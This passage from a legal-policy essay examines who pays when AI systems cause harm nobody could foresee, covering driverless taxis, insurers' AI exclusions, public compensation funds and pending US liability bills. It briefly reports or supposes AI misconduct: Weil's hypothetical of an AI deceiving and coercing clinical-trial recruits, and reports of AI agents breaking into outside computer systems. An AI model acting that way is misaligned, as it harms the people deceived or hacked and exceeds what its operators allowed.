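| Case | How far it got | What went wrong, or allegedly did | Emergent failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota (St. John) | Sent to trial | Faulty software design, never pinpointed | Probably not |
| *Quoine v B2C2* | Final appeal | Forgotten update, then a fallback price | Partly, through interaction |
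| *Moffatt v Air Canada* | Final decision | Wrong answer about fares | Unknown |
| *Walters v OpenAI* | Summary judgment for OpenAI | Invented accusation | Yes, of a known kind |
| *Garcia v Character Technologies* | Claims allowed, then settlement | Humanlike design, missing safeguards | Partly, if the allegations are true |
| *Benavides v Tesla* | Jury verdict, appeal pending | Known limits, marketing, missing safeguards | No |
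| *Jauregui v PACCAR* | Appeal ruling | Chosen limits on false alarms | No |
| *Amazon v Perplexity* | Appeal on a temporary order | Agent shopped as users asked | No |

Only *Walters* clearly involves a failure that nobody programmed, and by then it was well known that language models invent facts. *Quoine* involved a surprising interaction, but each program did exactly what its programmers had told it to do. The pending ChatGPT suits may add examples, since they concern what a model learned to say, though the claimants also blame hasty release and weak safeguards.

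No court in these cases has had to decide who pays when a learned policy causes a kind of harm that careful testing would have missed. Claimants have good reason to choose cases with a known weakness or a misleading advertisement, because these are easier to prove. Defendants often settle the claims they are most likely to lose. The first ruling on a new kind of failure may therefore take some time, and it will probably depend more on the older rules about foreseeability and undiscoverable defects than on any of these decisions.

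## Who bears the risk that remains

Suppose the passenger injured at noon has lost $100,000 in wages and medical costs, and the taxi company had taken every precaution worth its cost. The company licensed its driving system from a developer, and the passenger's son booked the ride on his account. The passenger, her son, the company, the developer, an insurer or a public fund could end up paying. The rules that decide who pays also affect which driving system the developer builds next and which one the company buys.

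### The passenger and her son

The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that "loss from accident must lie where it falls". If nobody was careless and the car wasn't defective, or if the development-risk defence protects the producer, the passenger bears the loss herself. Health insurance or sick pay may cover part of it.

The company then has no legal reason to count injuries like hers when it chooses a driving system. It may worry about its reputation, but otherwise it will compare price and speed. Passengers would value a system if they could avoid the hours when it drives poorly, but they can do so only if the company tells them which hours those are, and it would lose fares by telling them.

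A customer who books a ride normally pays only for harm that his own carelessness causes. A contract can change this with an indemnity, a promise to reimburse someone else's loss. The company could use the app's terms to make the son reimburse it for claims arising from his bookings, but courts often refuse to enforce such terms against consumers. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops a business from using a consumer contract to exclude liability for injuries caused by its negligence, but that is little help when nobody was negligent. The son is also the person least able to compare driving systems, so making him pay would not improve anyone's choice of system.

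### The taxi company

An employer pays when its driver carelessly injures someone, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A driving system isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't clearly apply to it. German law avoids the problem by making the keeper of a motor vehicle pay for injuries from its operation, even if nobody proves carelessness and whether or not a human was driving. The limit is usually €5 million per accident, but €10 million for automated driving.

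A company under such a rule has good reason to value predictability, because it controls where and when the cars run. If human drivers replaced the old system at night and did as well as the benefits office's caseworkers, 90 people a year would be injured, compared with 200 under the successor. At $100,000 an injury, that difference is worth $11 million a year, so the company would keep the old system if the drivers cost less than that.

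The taxi company's contract with the developer may leave it with most of the bill. Software suppliers often limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over the past year. Suppose the company pays $3 million a year in fees, and its passengers claim $20 million from it for the successor's 200 injuries. The developer would reimburse at most $3 million. If another $5 million of research would prevent 80 of those injuries, claims would fall to $12 million, but the developer would still owe $3 million, so the research would save it nothing. The taxi company could offer to pay for the research if it knew the research was possible.

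The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability for harm from its AI. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company that deployed the system would be liable in its place and could then seek reimbursement. Deploying firms would therefore prefer suppliers that can pay, which may not be those with the safest products. If the developer can pay and is already in the case, the court would have to dismiss the deploying firm unless it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. This part of the bill would give the taxi company little reason to arrange a handover at night, although state negligence law might still give it one.

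### A developer that pays only for foreseeable harm

Imagine the developer can offer one of two new driving systems. Engineers understand the first system's failures well, while the second fails more often and in stranger ways.

| | Predictable system | Less predictable system |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year | 100 | 150 |
| Injuries a court would call foreseeable | 100 | 60 |
| Developer's cost if it pays only for foreseeable harm | $10 million | $6 million |
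| Developer's cost if it pays for all harm | $10 million | $15 million |

If the developer pays only for foreseeable harm, the second system saves it $4 million a year and injures 50 more people. If it pays for everything, the second system costs it $5 million more, and it will choose the first unless the second earns at least that much extra. More generally, the developer saves money with the second system whenever

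f × 150 < 100

where f is the share of that system's harm that the developer has to pay for. Here f is 60/150, or 0.4, and the incentive disappears once it reaches two thirds.

Real courts would probably treat nearly all road injuries as foreseeable, and under negligence a developer that took reasonable care would pay for none of them. But f can also be low because scattered failures are harder to prove. A passenger injured by a known weakness can use the company's own records as evidence, while the noon passenger has to find an expert who can explain what went wrong.

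A developer that has to pay for all the harm its system causes has no reason to value predictability for its own sake. It would choose the successor, with its 200 injuries, over the old system, with its 400. It would prefer the old, predictable system only if people could use what they know about its failures to bring its total down.

### Tigers, dynamite and harm that care can't prevent

Strict liability for wild animals is one of the oldest rules that make people pay for harm even if they were careful. In *May v Burdett* (1846), an English court let a woman claim against the owner of a monkey that had bitten her, without proof that he had been careless. It was enough that he kept the monkey knowing it was dangerous. Under the traditional rule for dogs, owners are strictly liable only if they knew their particular dog was dangerous, though many American states have replaced that rule by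 statute.

If courts treated AI systems like dogs, a developer would become strictly liable for a system once it learned from testing that the system had a dangerous tendency. A developer that tested less might therefore pay less in damages, because it would be less likely to discover the tendency. Treating a whole class of systems like tigers, with strict liability whether or not the developer knew of the danger, would remove that advantage, but somebody would have to decide which systems belong in the class.

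American law similarly imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's current summary, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Posner reasoned that where care would not prevent accidents, strict liability gives a business a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. He refused to apply it in that case, which concerned a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak.

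This reasoning applies well to an unpredictable policy. If more testing won't reveal where the policy fails, its developer can still release it to fewer people or keep it away from dangerous equipment. Driverless taxis probably don't qualify, since driving is common and these cars may injure fewer people than human drivers do. An agent that can break into a hospital's computers is more likely to qualify, at least when a patient suffers physical harm.

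Strict liability doesn't cover every unforeseen harm. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mink on a farm in Washington state, and the mothers killed their young. The court refused to apply strict liability because frightening animals is not one of the risks that make blasting unusually dangerous, which are flying rock and violent shaking. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from an English tannery had seeped into a water supply more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that strict liability for dangerous substances applies only if the kind of damage was foreseeable. A developer might therefore escape liability under these older rules if its system causes a wholly new kind of harm.

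### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and releasing some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow, because a court will look for a specific precaution the developer missed and will seldom ask whether the developer should have released the system at all.

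Ordinary damages can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave nobody to sue it. Weil would therefore increase the damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. The developer can compensate the people who fall ill, but a system willing to do this might have done something far worse. Weil would make the developer pay punitive damages for taking that risk, even if no human acted maliciously.

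Suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer with $50 billion of assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $500,000. Suppose the same flaw also has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident first. Punitive damages of $2 billion for that accident would raise the developer's expected payment to about $100 million, roughly equal to the expected harm.

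Weil's approach answers Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability gives a developer no reason to prefer the less destructive of two disasters it can't pay for, because it ties punitive damages to how bad the disaster could have been. But it works only if a smaller accident comes first. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller accident caused $10 million of harm, Weil's approach would require 200 times the compensation.

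Weil also proposes that legislators require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Developers could then pay for greater harms, and insurers would have a reason to examine a system before its release.

### Whether lawsuits bring out information

Sharkey's case for liability is instead that lawsuits bring out information about products. The US Supreme Court has pointed out that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers know more about their own products. When injured patients sue, manufacturers study the danger, and the regulator can use the results to change its requirements. Sharkey thinks product liability could bring out similar information about AI until regulators know enough to write detailed safety rules.

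Sharkey also expects liability to reach developers whose models other companies build on. In *Air & Liquid Systems v DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine might have to warn of asbestos parts that others added later, if it had reason to know of the danger. The supplier of a general driving model might similarly have to warn taxi companies if it knows that an adjustment makes the cars less safe.

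The argument supports holding developers liable, but it doesn't show that they should pay when nobody was careless. Negligence claims may reveal more information, because claimants have to investigate what the company knew and did. But making developers pay for all harm would reduce the temptation not to look, which Rane described. Confidential settlements can keep the results of either kind of claim from regulators.

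### Bankruptcy and withdrawn products

Strict liability could make companies avoid a product that is safer on average. Suppose human taxi drivers in a city injure 500 people a year, and their employers pay for the 150 injuries in which the passenger can prove carelessness. An AI fleet would injure only 200 people, but under strict liability its operator would pay for all of them. Switching to AI would prevent 300 injuries a year but raise the operator's costs from $15 million to $20 million, so a company that looked only at its own costs would keep the human drivers.

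The German rule avoids this because it also applies to human-driven cars. Under that rule, the company would pay $50 million with human drivers and $20 million with AI. The objection is strongest when a legislature imposes strict liability on AI but leaves the alternative under negligence.

Fear of lawsuits has driven useful products off the market before. In *Bruesewitz v Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that claims over the whooping-cough vaccine in the 1980s led two of the three American manufacturers to stop selling it. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Many of the claims rested on disputed evidence that the vaccine caused brain damage, so the episode shows the cost of uncertain litigation as much as the cost of compensating real injuries.

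Insolvency creates the opposite problem. Strict liability may discourage an established company from releasing a risky policy and leave the business to a start-up with few assets to lose. Large companies can also move risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance reduces the problem if insurers are willing to sell it.

### Insurers

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the injured person if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The noon passenger would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective.

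An insurer can price 200 scattered injuries as easily as 200 injuries at night, as long as the yearly total is fairly steady, because it doesn't need to know which trip will go wrong. The taxi company has a financial reason to prevent injuries if its premium depends on its record. If every fleet pays the same premium, the company gains nothing by choosing a safer system.

Failures that happen together are more dangerous for insurers than failures that happen independently. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, an insurer covering them all expects to pay $10 million a year and might collect $12 million in premiums. If the failures are independent, its payments will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms use the same model and one flaw can trigger every failure at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years but owes $1 billion about once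 a century. The average annual payment is the same, but in the second case the insurer could easily go bankrupt.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover that would apply to claims involving almost any use of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported that by July insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk more generally. In November Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, described exclusions spreading through general liability and professional policies, and warned that most customers hadn't checked their policies.

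An exclusion leaves the loss with the business, or with the victim if the business can't pay. Whether an exclusion applies depends heavily on its wording. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly in insurance policies, so an exclusion with those words might apply even where AI played only a small part. If an AI program schedules a shop's cleaners and a customer slips on a wet floor, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI. An exclusion for generative AI alone might not apply to a driving system that produces no text or images.

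John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in insurers continuing to sell it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think-tank report that found a divided market, in which policies that don't mention AI could also lead to disputed claims.

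Insurers also have few past losses to work from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that companies that merely use AI barely appear yet in a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. These companies may cause little harm, or claims against them may not have started. An insurer that can't tell which explanation is right will charge more or refuse cover, possibly even for an AI policy that is safer than the people it replaces.

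### Public funds

Vaccine makers were leaving the market, so Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began in 1988. It pays injured people without requiring them to prove carelessness or a defect. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it prevents. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Payments for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000. In return, the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits, including claims that they should have designed the vaccine differently.

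A similar fund could pay the noon passenger quickly, since a collision is easy to recognise. It would be less useful for a new kind of harm. A person whose injury isn't on the vaccine programme's list has to prove that the vaccine caused it, which is hard when nobody has seen such an injury before. The flat tax also gives a manufacturer no reason to choose the safer of two vaccines. A fund for driverless taxis could fix this by charging fleet operators according to the injuries their taxis cause.

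In nuclear power, by contrast, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of each large American reactor site to carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. Because every operator pays for a serious accident at any plant, each has a financial reason to care how the others run theirs. AI developers might watch one another more closely under such a system, if they could agree to share information about dangerous failures.

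Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks when the public benefit is less clear than it is for vaccines. This is a good objection to using public money to cover the risks of an entertainment chatbot, but a weaker one for a system that diagnoses cancer. Tran also points out that harm may cross borders, so an injured person may live in a country with no fund, a weak insurance market and little power over a foreign developer.

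### The withdrawn European directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside its new product liability rules. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's harmful output.

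The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with purely financial losses, whom the new product liability rules leave out, lost the most from this, because the directive might have helped them prove fault. The directive would not have helped the noon passenger, because the company had taken reasonable care and there was no fault to prove.

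### The American bills

The AI LEAD Act would go further. Its definition of a product's "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer couldn't argue that an emergent failure wasn't part of the design. But someone claiming a defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Another provision would make developers strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if they took "all possible care". The U.S. Senate text doesn't repeat the requirement of foreseeable risk there, though the use or misuse must be reasonably foreseeable. The noon passenger would rely on this provision, and the developer would reply that she was relabelling a design claim to avoid the rules for such claims. The bill doesn't make clear who would win.

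Senators have taken more interest in liability since AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside computer systems, sometimes during tests. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley summed up his position at a hearing on 30 September as "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, that is strict liability. But the legislation he had announced the day before would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

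Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main US law against hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This would help victims where the present law requires proof that someone intended the intrusion. But if an agent gets past reasonable safeguards, the company it hacks would still bear the loss.

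Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing negligence and product liability law may already cover some of these incidents. He also urged them to consider strict liability where an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Unlike Hawley's bill, that rule would move the remaining loss to the developer. Republicans on the committee were more worried about falling behind China.

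A lawsuit filed the day before the hearing won't settle who pays either. Liu reports that the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is asking a Californian court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but it isn't seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Other proposals divide the risk differently. In September, Senate negotiators discussed requiring companies to mitigate known major risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). That duty would not cover risks a developer has not found. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead protect developers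 when licensed professionals use their products, but only if the developers publish a description of the model and its key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. Doctors would then carry more of the risk in return for information that may not show which patients the model will misdiagnose.

Congress has passed none of these bills. AIP's tracking page, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025), lists no action on that bill after its introduction. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan AI legislation from January that may clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They have not yet published a bill, and President Trump could veto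 one that he thinks would slow American companies down.
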